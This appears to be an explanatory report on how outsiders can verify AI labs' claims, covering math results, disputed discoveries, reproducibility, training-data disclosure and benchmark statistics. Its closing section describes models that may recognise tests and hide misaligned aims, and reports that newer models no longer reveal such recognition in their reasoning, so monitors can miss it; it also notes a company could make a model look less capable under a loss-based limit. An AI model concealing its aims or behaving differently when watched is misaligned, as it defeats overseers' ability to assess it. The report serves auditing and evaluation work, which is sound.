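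OpenAI said that it had drawn on these recommendations for its release of 6 October. It followed some of them much more closely than others:

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Model's name | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Prompts | Published them for ten results |
| Summary of the reasoning | Published one for the same ten results |
| Time and cost | Estimated computing use, on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
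| Failed problems | Gave the number of problems attempted, about 4,000 |
| Independent repository | Used its own GitHub repository, with a protocol for revisions, while looking for a community-hosted alternative |
| Formal proofs | Released many and promised more |
| Support for understanding | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
| No more testing on proprietary models | Declined |

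Ten of the 372 results, under 3%, have prompts and summaries. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI's description of the summaries as "reasoning traces", since they are compressed accounts of the model's attempts. But AGMAI had asked only for a summary, so the larger shortfall is that so few results have one. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, the missing prompts would be short, and easy to publish unless OpenAI has commercial reasons to keep them secret.

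The computing estimate is more informative. Leech and colleagues convert three hours of ChatGPT Pro into very roughly $100 to $1,000, so a typical result could not have used anything like the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. But this is an average, and some results may have cost much more. According to OpenAI's repository, the proof about the zeros of the zeta function, the most celebrated in the release, did not come from the standard procedure. A figure for each result, as AGMAI requested, would show what that proof cost.

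The sharpest disagreement is over OpenAI's refusal to stop internal testing. The company argued that it needs to evaluate its models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists, and said it was working to release the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that some mathematicians doubt they can build on the findings without access to the model. Capucci's (2026) summary of AGMAI's advice highlights its remark that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. Access would also make the claims easier to audit, because outsiders could run the published prompts. OpenAI reasonably argues that a lab must test a model before releasing it, but it could do much of that testing on problems like First Proof's, which mathematicians have already solved in private.

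### How often the model succeeded

OpenAI's model attempted approximately 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). OpenAI reported results on 372 of them, which is a success rate of 9.3% if every reported result counts as a success. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. The success rate is 5.9% if only the claimed full solutions count, which is about 234 problems.

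Including the failures also raises the estimate of computing time per result. The model attempted almost eleven problems for each one on which it produced a result. If a failed attempt used as much computing time as a successful one, each result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro instead of three. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on how long the failed attempts ran.

Leech and colleagues compare the 9.3% with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but don't describe the problems behind the earlier figure. If the 45% refers to the "more than 100" solved problems of 21 September, the model had attempted more than about 220 by then. A team choosing 220 problems can favour those that suit its model, but this is much harder with 4,000. The later problems may also have been harder, or OpenAI may have spent less computing on each. So the fall from 45% to 9.3%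 is not evidence that the model got worse, and the 45% is not a forecast of how it would do on a problem a mathematician brings to it. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would need to publish both lists of problems, how it chose them, the number of attempts at each, and what it counted as a solution. The 6 October announcement lists reasoning summaries, computing estimates and attempt statistics among the details it provides, but not how OpenAI chose the problems.

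### The argument of *The Refutability Gap*

*The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) had raised many of these problems in January. It argues that claims about the reasoning ability of language models often fail Karl Popper's test that a scientific statement must be possible to disprove. People outside the lab can't search the training data, so they can't rule out that a "new" result was already there, perhaps in another language or formulation. Developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Labs seldom publish transcripts, and a single transcript may not be enough because many models carry summaries from one chat to the next.

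Mossel also objects that labs are less likely to report failed attempts than successful ones, which exaggerates what the models can do, and that a claim that AI made researchers faster needs an estimate of what the same people could have done with the same resources but without AI. Mossel therefore wants labs to publish the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the resulting model and the full transcript. A lab that claims greater efficiency should also list who worked on the project, how much effort they put in and what resources they used.

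OpenAI's releases support the complaint about unreported failures. The ten solutions it released in the summer came with no count of the problems that went unsolved. The October release included that count, and the resulting success rate of 9.3% gives a very different impression from a list of solutions. The complaint about transcripts still applies to nearly all of the October results. The complaint about changing models also still applies, because OpenAI began training this model only on 28 August and outsiders don't know which version produced which proof.

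The objection about comparisons is weaker here. If mathematicians have tried for decades to solve a problem and failed, their failure is a rough baseline for what people could do without the model. The baseline is less reliable for obscure problems that few people have tried, and it can't show that AI made a particular team faster.

Mossel's demand for the training data also goes beyond what is needed to check some claims. A complete, time-stamped log could refute the claim that one prompt produced a proof, even if the training data stayed secret. The data matter when the dispute is about where the ideas came from. The full solution to a famous open problem is unlikely to have been in the training set, but the key idea might have been.

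### Whose ideas were they?

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which announced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, led to a dispute over how the result was obtained. Willison (2026), in a piece of the same title, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI said that it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved, and that these inspired it to try all the open ones. It said its agents reached their proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started.

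Buckmaster asked OpenAI when it had sent the first prompt. By Buckmaster's account, the two sides eventually agreed that it did so after information about the pair's work had reached the company. Even a rumour is useful, because a lab can learn from it which problem is worth a large computing budget. AGMAI's fifth item, on how AI came to be used on each problem, would cover this.

Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and reported getting no answer. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had accessed the pair's private data, but initially said it could not rule out that de-identified usage data had helped improve its models. No evidence proves that the drafts influenced the proof, but the dates don't rule it out, because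 the breakthrough came 13 days before training began. To settle the point, an auditor would need a list of the data used to train that model, with dates, and the logs of everything the agents looked up.

### Anthropic's CRISPR-like enzyme system

A similar dispute arose in biology, where no proof checker can confirm even the result. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

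Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN, October 2026). Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, September 2026).

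Anthropic's two statements address copying but have little bearing on Mestre's suspicion about guidance. The best evidence about guidance would be the timestamped instructions to the agents, which would show who chose the databases, what features the agents were looking for at the start, and whether people redirected them. Mestre's suspicion would look well founded if the first instructions already described a distinctive feature of the Copenhagen system, while Anthropic's account would look much better if the agents started from a broad request and narrowed it themselves. A list of everything the agents flagged, with a record of who picked this system from it, would show whether people made the final choice. Records of earlier searches would also help, since the 21 hours might cover only the last of several.

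The Copenhagen team holds part of the evidence on influence, since its chats with Claude would establish what it shared and when. An auditor could compare those chats with Anthropic's training records and its logs of who opened user transcripts. The auditor could also search the training data for the enzymes' sequences, which are easier to find than a mathematical idea because they are strings of letters. A prose description of the system would be harder to find.

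Anthropic could also repeat the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before the Copenhagen team shared its work. If that version found the same system from the same instructions, and the instructions contained no hints from the unpublished work, Claude could have made the discovery without the team's work. Independent discovery is plausible because two groups searching the same databases can find the same thing. If the older version failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because it might be a weaker model.

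## Code, model weights and training data

Only Anthropic could run that comparison, because it has not released the weights of any version of Claude. With the weights, outsiders could repeat the search, but they could not repeat the training that produced the model. A full rerun of a machine-learning result needs everything in this table:

| If this is missing | Outsiders cannot test |
|---|---|
| Code | whether the experiment that ran is the one the lab describes |
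| Software versions | whether a small gain came from the method or from an upgraded library |
| Settings, such as the learning rate | whether the lab tuned the old method as carefully as the new one |
| Random seeds | whether an exact repeat gives the same numbers |
| Training data | what the model could have learned from, and how much the data contributed |
| Order of the data | what the model had seen by a given point |
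| Final weights | how this particular model behaves |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | when an ability appeared |
| Logs | how often training failed or restarted, and how much computing it used |
| Hardware details | claims about speed and cost |

Some of this information takes almost no effort to supply. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on training chatbots, lists a hash for every model downloaded for its experiments, so readers can get the same files even if the developer later releases different ones under the same name.

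### Why honest reruns differ

Two people who run the same code on the same data can get different results. Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so a different seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) produces a different model. Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation, because computers round as they add, and the order of addition can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and may combine the pieces in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so these tiny differences can grow.

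Software has larger effects. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists one record that came from upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training. The upgrade alone cut the time from 178 to 173.8 seconds, or 2.4%. The three improvements before it had saved between 0.4% and 0.8% each, so testing any of them while also changing the PyTorch version would have measured mostly the effect of the version change. Software differences can also change test scores. On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, some correct answers could fail under a different operating system or version of Python, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

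To tell an honest difference from a failed replication, the lab and the outsider need a tolerance, preferably one they agree on before the rerun. The usual way to set it is to train several times with different seeds and measure the spread. Suppose a lab's five runs score 61.0, 61.4, 61.6, 61.9 and 62.1. The mean is 61.6 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.43. If the scores follow a bell curve, then 95% of the time a sixth honest run will land within

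61.6 ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5),

which is between 60.3 and 62.9. The 2.78 is the standard statistical multiplier for a sample of five. A rerun that scores 59 is a good reason to look for a missing setting or a false claim. A rerun that scores 61.2 is consistent with the lab's figure, but it could not confirm that the method beats an older one by half a point, because half a point is well inside the tolerance. Labs rarely train their largest models more than once, so for those the tolerance has to come from smaller models and is partly a guess.

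### Open weights and full openness

With an open-weight model, outsiders can repeat the developer's tests under any settings they like. They can read the exact probability the model gives to each possible next word, inspect its internal workings, and retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive. They also know that the model will not change between tests.

The weights are only the end product of training, though, and many combinations of data and method could produce models that behave alike. OpenAI's *gpt oss* card, which describes an open-weight model, specifies the number and size of the attention heads in each layer and a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into words and word fragments, called tokens) with 201,088 entries. It describes the training data much more vaguely, as a text-only dataset with trillions of tokens. Nobody could retrain the model from that description or confirm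 that a particular book was left out. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* points out that most models that companies call open source are like this.

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, releases nearly everything. On 30 November 2026 it released the latest models in its Olmo family. These are five small base models, which have had only the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) gives their sizes as 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. *Ai2 の Olmicro* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, lists the training data, the code, the evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training, among the released files. Outsiders can therefore test claims about how these models learned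 as well as what they can do. For the larger Olmo 3, released a year earlier, Ai2 also published the training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*.

Outsiders have already used this material to study benchmark contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can make a model's progress look larger than it is. Removing only exact copies would miss these paraphrases. If only the weights had been released, the researchers could not have searched the training data for them.

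Checkpoints have also been useful on their own. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of an earlier Olmo model, from its first billion tokens of training to about four trillion. The study compared the model's internal activity with brain scans and found that the model began to predict the left hemisphere differently from the right as its command of grammar developed. The final model alone could not have shown when these two changes happened. The study used Olmo because its authors knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints.

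However, the claims that matter most are about other models. *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, a guide to the release, says that the Olmo 3 models can be retrained from scratch with the published material but lag behind the best frontier models. Research on contamination in Olmo gives good reason to suspect the same problem in closed models, but it doesn't measure the problem there.

### When a full rerun costs too much

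Small training runs have become cheap. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes training a 3.8-billion-parameter model on eight rented chips in 43 hours, with every setting in one configuration file. The run used 65 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations. At the same price per operation, a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cost about $6.6 million. Few outsiders would pay that to check one claim, but they can check part of it for less.

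Outsiders can test a lab's method on a smaller model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of public model designs and public datasets from different years, repeating runs with several seeds. They found that, at 10^19 operations, better data since 2019 had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. An outsider could use the same approach to test a lab's claim that a new method halves the compute needed for training. But 10^19 is a millionth of the EU threshold, and some methods help small models more than large ones, while others help large models more. A failure at small scale is therefore stronger evidence against the lab's explanation of why the method works than against its figure for the large model.

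An outsider can also rerun a short stretch of the original training. This requires the weights at the start of the stretch, the running averages that the training program keeps and that affect the next step, and the same data in the same order. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, comes with 386 full training states, mostly 40 billion tokens apart, plus the data order and the code to regenerate the data behind any step. An outsider can load one state, train to the next, and compare the result with the published one. The tolerance can be tighter than for a full rerun because small differences have less time to grow.

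An auditor can check a training run by rerunning a random sample of stretches. If a lab had falsified a tenth of a long run, an auditor who reran 20 random stretches would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of hitting at least one false stretch. The lab must hand over all the states before it learns which stretches the auditor will pick. Some schemes for cryptographic proof of training build on this idea. These reruns test only the run that the lab presents, so they would not uncover earlier runs that failed.

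Examining the numbers that the lab recorded during or after training takes the least computing, almost none, but the outsider has to trust those numbers. OpenAI's most detailed disclosure about its own training is of this kind.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, reports how well OpenAI's base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text they were not trained on. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on safety limits based on this measure, and acknowledged that publishing the results shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

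The measure is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it: give the model the start of a text, note the probability p that it assigned to the token that actually comes next, and repeat for all N tokens. Then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4 (lower is better for both). A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

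In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted loss against release date for the 13 published models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. In terms of perplexity, the fall went from about 2% a year to about 14%. The fit estimates four numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) from about a dozen points, so the acceleration is much better established than the exact factor of seven.

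Other readers compared individual models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and concludes that most of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later stages of training. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. Before November, outsiders could not have separated OpenAI's progress in pretraining from its progress in later stages.

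However, nobody outside OpenAI can recompute any point on the chart, because the base models are not public and the test text is OpenAI's own code. The company has good reason to test on this code, since the models can't have trained on it. *GPT 4.5*, notes on an earlier discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes them as valuing the codebase for testing because they know it is "not out there". Publishing the code would let outsiders check the chart, but it would spoil the code as a test, just as publishing benchmark questions spoils them.

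This leaves several doubts that only OpenAI can settle. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and readers worried that the chart might not correct for the change. A file with a total loss of 1,000 has a loss of 2.0 per token if the tokenizer cuts it into 500 tokens, but 2.5 if the tokenizer cuts it into 400, even though the model predicts the file equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but outsiders can't do that without the file. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their progress.

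Outsiders could test the objection about code on other models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all of which appeared after the models' training ended. Ivanov corrected for the models' different tokenizers. The results on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, which makes Ord's explanation less likely, although OpenAI may have shifted towards code more sharply than the developers of those models did.

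People also disagree about the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues, without claiming certainty, that the break shows people catching up on delayed work, and that AI need not have sped up the research. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as bringing two years of research together. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help. If computation explains most of the fall in loss, OpenAI mainly trained bigger models; otherwise, it found better methods or data. Outsiders would still need the company's research records to learn whether people or AI found them.

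Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. A second curve is welcome, but a lower loss shows that one company's model is better only if both companies used the same text and corrected for their tokenizers. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could easily build a shared test set. They also warn that if a limit depended on loss, a company could make its model look less capable than it is. For example, a very capable model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on text that contains it, because the model gives some real words a probability of zero. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

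### How much of the training data to publish

If a company publishes all the data it used to train a model, a novelist can check whether her book was included. She can search for any passage, including loose paraphrases, and see which copy the company used. Researchers can also retrain the model without the book to measure how the book affected it.

A searchable index would answer the novelist's main question without releasing the data. She could type in a distinctive sentence and see whether it occurs. Ai2 runs an index called infini-gram, which searches collections too large for most people to download, and researchers have used it with Olmo 3 to study how models reason about drug names. But an index that matches exact wording will miss a translation or a paraphrase, and if the company runs the index, she has to trust that it covers all the training data.

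A list of training data sources may not be enough for an author to tell whether a model was trained on her book. The list might include a collection that contains the book, but companies usually filter data and remove duplicates before training, so the book may have been dropped. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A summary can be enough to show that a company used its customers' messages, for example, but it is of little use for testing a claim about a particular text, because it might give only the share of the data that came from books, such as 5%.

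Copyright is the most common obstacle to disclosing more. A developer may have a legal argument for training on a book but no right to distribute copies. A dataset licence does not necessarily solve this. *SwaFlow* uses a corpus under the ODC-By licence, which permits redistribution but covers rights in the database, not in the individual texts. Auditors face the same problem. Ivanov published the code for the loss measurements but withheld the scraped test text for copyright reasons. Anyone can rerun the scraping scripts, though they may not collect identical text. They can also ask Ivanov privately for the original. Sharing a private copy with people who want to check the work is a sensible compromise, and labs could do the same for parts of their training data.

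Privacy is harder to handle this way. Web pages contain names, addresses and medical details, and a person who gets a page taken down cannot delete the copies in a dataset thousands of people have downloaded. Chatbot conversations, which some companies use for later training, are even more sensitive. An index that shows only short extracts reduces exposure, but a stranger could still search it for someone's name.

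Safety is a reason to withhold a small part of the training data. A developer may remove documents that would help someone build a biological weapon, and publishing a list of those documents would make them easier to find. The developer could still publish the rest of the data, describe the filter in general terms, and let a confidential auditor check what it removed. Safety does not justify withholding harmless documents such as recipes and football reports, which a company is more likely to keep secret for legal or commercial reasons.

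### Testing whether a model trained on a text

If the company publishes nothing, the novelist can try a membership test, which looks for traces of a text in the model's behaviour. The simplest kind measures the model's loss on the text, since models tend to predict text they trained on better than similar text they didn't. But a passage full of clichés is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it, and a single page among trillions of tokens may leave almost no trace.

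Tests of whether a text was in a model's training data are best evaluated on fully open models, because the right answers are known. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that several such tests barely beat guessing in most settings on models trained on a public dataset. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) used a much stronger test, which compares the model with many others that the tester trains with and without the text. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, this test still identified the training text less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of its results for individual texts changed with the random seed.

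Even a high score would not prove that a model was trained on the novelist's book. She would also need to know how often the test wrongly flags models that weren't trained on it, and she can't measure that without such a model. Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr (2024) make this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* and suggest methods that avoid the problem. In one, she would write 1,000 versions of a sentence that differ only in a random number, publish one at random with her book and keep the other 999 secret. If the model never trained on the published version, that version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. But she has to plant the sentence before the company collects its data, and she needs access to the model's probabilities, which open weights provide and many commercial services don't. If the test finds nothing, the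 model may still have trained on the sentence without retaining it.

The most convincing evidence that a model was trained on a text is that it can reproduce long passages word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost entirely, though even the largest models tested had not memorised most books. Chance can't explain matches that long, but the result doesn't show where the text came from. Meta could have used a pirated copy, a purchased one or many long quotations from websites, and an auditor would need its records of what it collected to find out which.

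## Evaluation results and safety tests

If a model trained on a benchmark's questions, its score partly measures memory. Scores can also mislead when the questions are new, because a lab makes many choices between picking the tasks and announcing the result. Suppose a lab announces that its model solved 140 of 200 tasks on a programming benchmark, a score of 70%. Almost any of the lab's choices could have moved that score by several points, so outsiders need to know about each one.

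### From the task to the headline

A reported score may cover only part of a benchmark. Suppose a model solves 140 of the 200 tasks a lab used, or 70%, but the benchmark has 250. If the model would have solved only 20 of the 50 omitted tasks, its full score would be 64%. Labs can have good reasons to omit tasks, but they should publish the list of tasks they used. Anthropic's model announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2*, labels the score of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1 "offline set, partial".

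The lab also has to name the exact version of the model, since scores can change before release. METR tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dates its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before it published them (METR, 2026). Anyone who repeats the test on the released model is testing a slightly different model.

The lab should release the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, and list the tools the model had and whether it had internet access, because both the prompt and the tools can affect the results. A prompt that tells the model to run its code before answering can help it catch typing errors that would have made a solution fail, and a model with a search engine may find a published answer.

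A full disclosure gives the effort setting and the limits on time and tokens, because more computation usually helps a model, but not always. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first listed "max" as the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on a test called Vending-Bench. In June 2026, two days after publishing the card, the company corrected the setting to "high". Until then, outsiders following the card would have used the wrong setting.

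Extra attempts raise a model's score on tests that require only one success, but lower it on tests of resistance to attack. A model that withstands each attack with 99% probability has only a 37% chance of withstanding 100 independent attacks. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports resistance to one kind of jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety training) as a function of the number of attempts the attacker gets.

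A person or program then has to grade the answers. A grader that wrongly accepts one in ten incorrect answers would raise a count of 133 correct answers to about 140. If the lab releases the answers along with the grading program or instructions, outsiders can grade them again.

Labs exclude tasks and average scores in the last steps of an evaluation, which readers rarely see. Suppose a model solves 140 of 200 tasks, or 70%. If the lab drops ten unsolved tasks because the model ran out of time on them, the score rises to 140 of 190, or 74%. If the model solved 120 of 150 easy tasks and 20 of 50 hard ones, counting every task equally gives 70%, but averaging the scores for the two groups gives 60%. Readers can calculate the score either way if the lab publishes the result for each task, including the excluded ones.

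Several of these choices contributed to a dispute over OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better software around the model, and noted that the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other. The released model also differed from the version OpenAI had tested in December. Both scores may have been accurate, but outsiders could not determine how much each difference contributed to the gap.

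### How much of a score is chance

Even with everything disclosed, 70% is an estimate. The 200 tasks are a sample of the tasks that someone could have set, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a score p on n independent tasks, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, here from roughly 64% to 76%. The standard error formula fails if the tasks are related. If the 200 tasks came from 40 pieces of software, five from each, a model that solved one task would be more likely to solve the other four from the same software. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the standard error rises to 5.6 points.

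A small lead on a capability test is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview a set of expert-level hacking challenges. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference AISI described as within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Establishing a gap of 2.8 points would take about 2,000 independent tasks if each model tried each task once, and AISI's whole suite has only 95, including the easier levels.

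Large differences between models' scores hold up when sampling error is taken into account. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The difference is 23 percentage points with a standard error of about four, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time, so the higher success rate could be luck.

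Scores also vary when a lab reruns the same tasks, because a model's output is partly random. If the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs will average 72.3%, the best of ten 73.1% and the best of twenty 73.7%. A lab that published only its best run would seem to have improved the model by two to four points without changing it. The lab can rule this out by fixing the number of runs in advance and publishing every score.

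A developer can also inflate a model's score by testing many variants and reporting the best result. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, with a score of 1417. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later came 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch, though LMArena disputed parts of the paper's analysis. On average, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about two standard deviations above its true level. But Maverick fell so far that the special tuning probably mattered more than luck.

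### Public and secret test sets

Outsiders can check a benchmark for faulty tasks only if the tasks are public, but public tasks may end up in training data. OpenAI cited both faulty tasks and exposure in training when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks, in February 2026. It had examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, about 82. Anyone could have found these faults because the tasks were public, but every leading model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or specific details for some of the tasks, so those tasks had evidently been in its training data.

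Secret tests avoid this problem, but readers have to trust whoever wrote them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI built one fixed set of jailbreak prompts by having attacker models write prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Older models were therefore bound to do badly on that set. If OpenAI built the set behind the 91.5% in the same way, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts, but outsiders can't tell how much. OpenAI does have a good reason to keep some tests secret, since it draws them from users' conversations.

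Testing a model on new tasks can show whether an older benchmark score overstates its ability. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Some of the 61-point drop may be due to the newer vulnerabilities being harder to exploit, rather than to contamination. To separate the two effects, the benchmark's makers would need to match the old and new tasks for difficulty, for example by timing human experts on both. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the lower score, because the 100% alone would have been badly misleading.

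However, new tasks take a lot of work to build and soon become outdated. AISI spent five months building its newest simulated network, and two models beat it the first time AISI used it.

Under delayed release, a benchmark's makers keep the tasks secret while labs compete on them and publish them afterwards. Outsiders can then find the faults and correct the old scores, but customers and regulators may already have acted on those scores. Delay works better for benchmarks replaced every few months than for those meant to last for years.

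A trusted custodian, an outside body that holds the tasks and runs the tests, can protect a benchmark for longer, but it needs to be independent of the labs. In January 2025, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI kept a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. Even an independent custodian usually has to send the questions to the lab's computers to get answers, so it needs an enforceable promise that the lab will not store the questions or train on them.

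Outsiders can judge the quality of a secret test from a published sample of its tasks. If an auditor examines 30 tasks and finds none faulty, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of all the tasks are faulty. This works only if the sample is random, so someone other than the lab should draw it. In the best arrangement, a custodian runs a test made of recent, secret tasks, publishes a random sample of them with the scores, and releases the rest when it retires the test.

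### Models that recognise a test

All of this applies to safety tests, but their results can also depend on what the model believes about its situation. Developers train models partly by rewarding good behaviour in artificial scenarios, so a model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble those scenarios. A model with aims that its developers would reject has a reason to hide them during a test. A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes a scenario is fictional may do something reckless that it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt.

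Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so an auditor who looks for suspicion in the reasoning can miss it.

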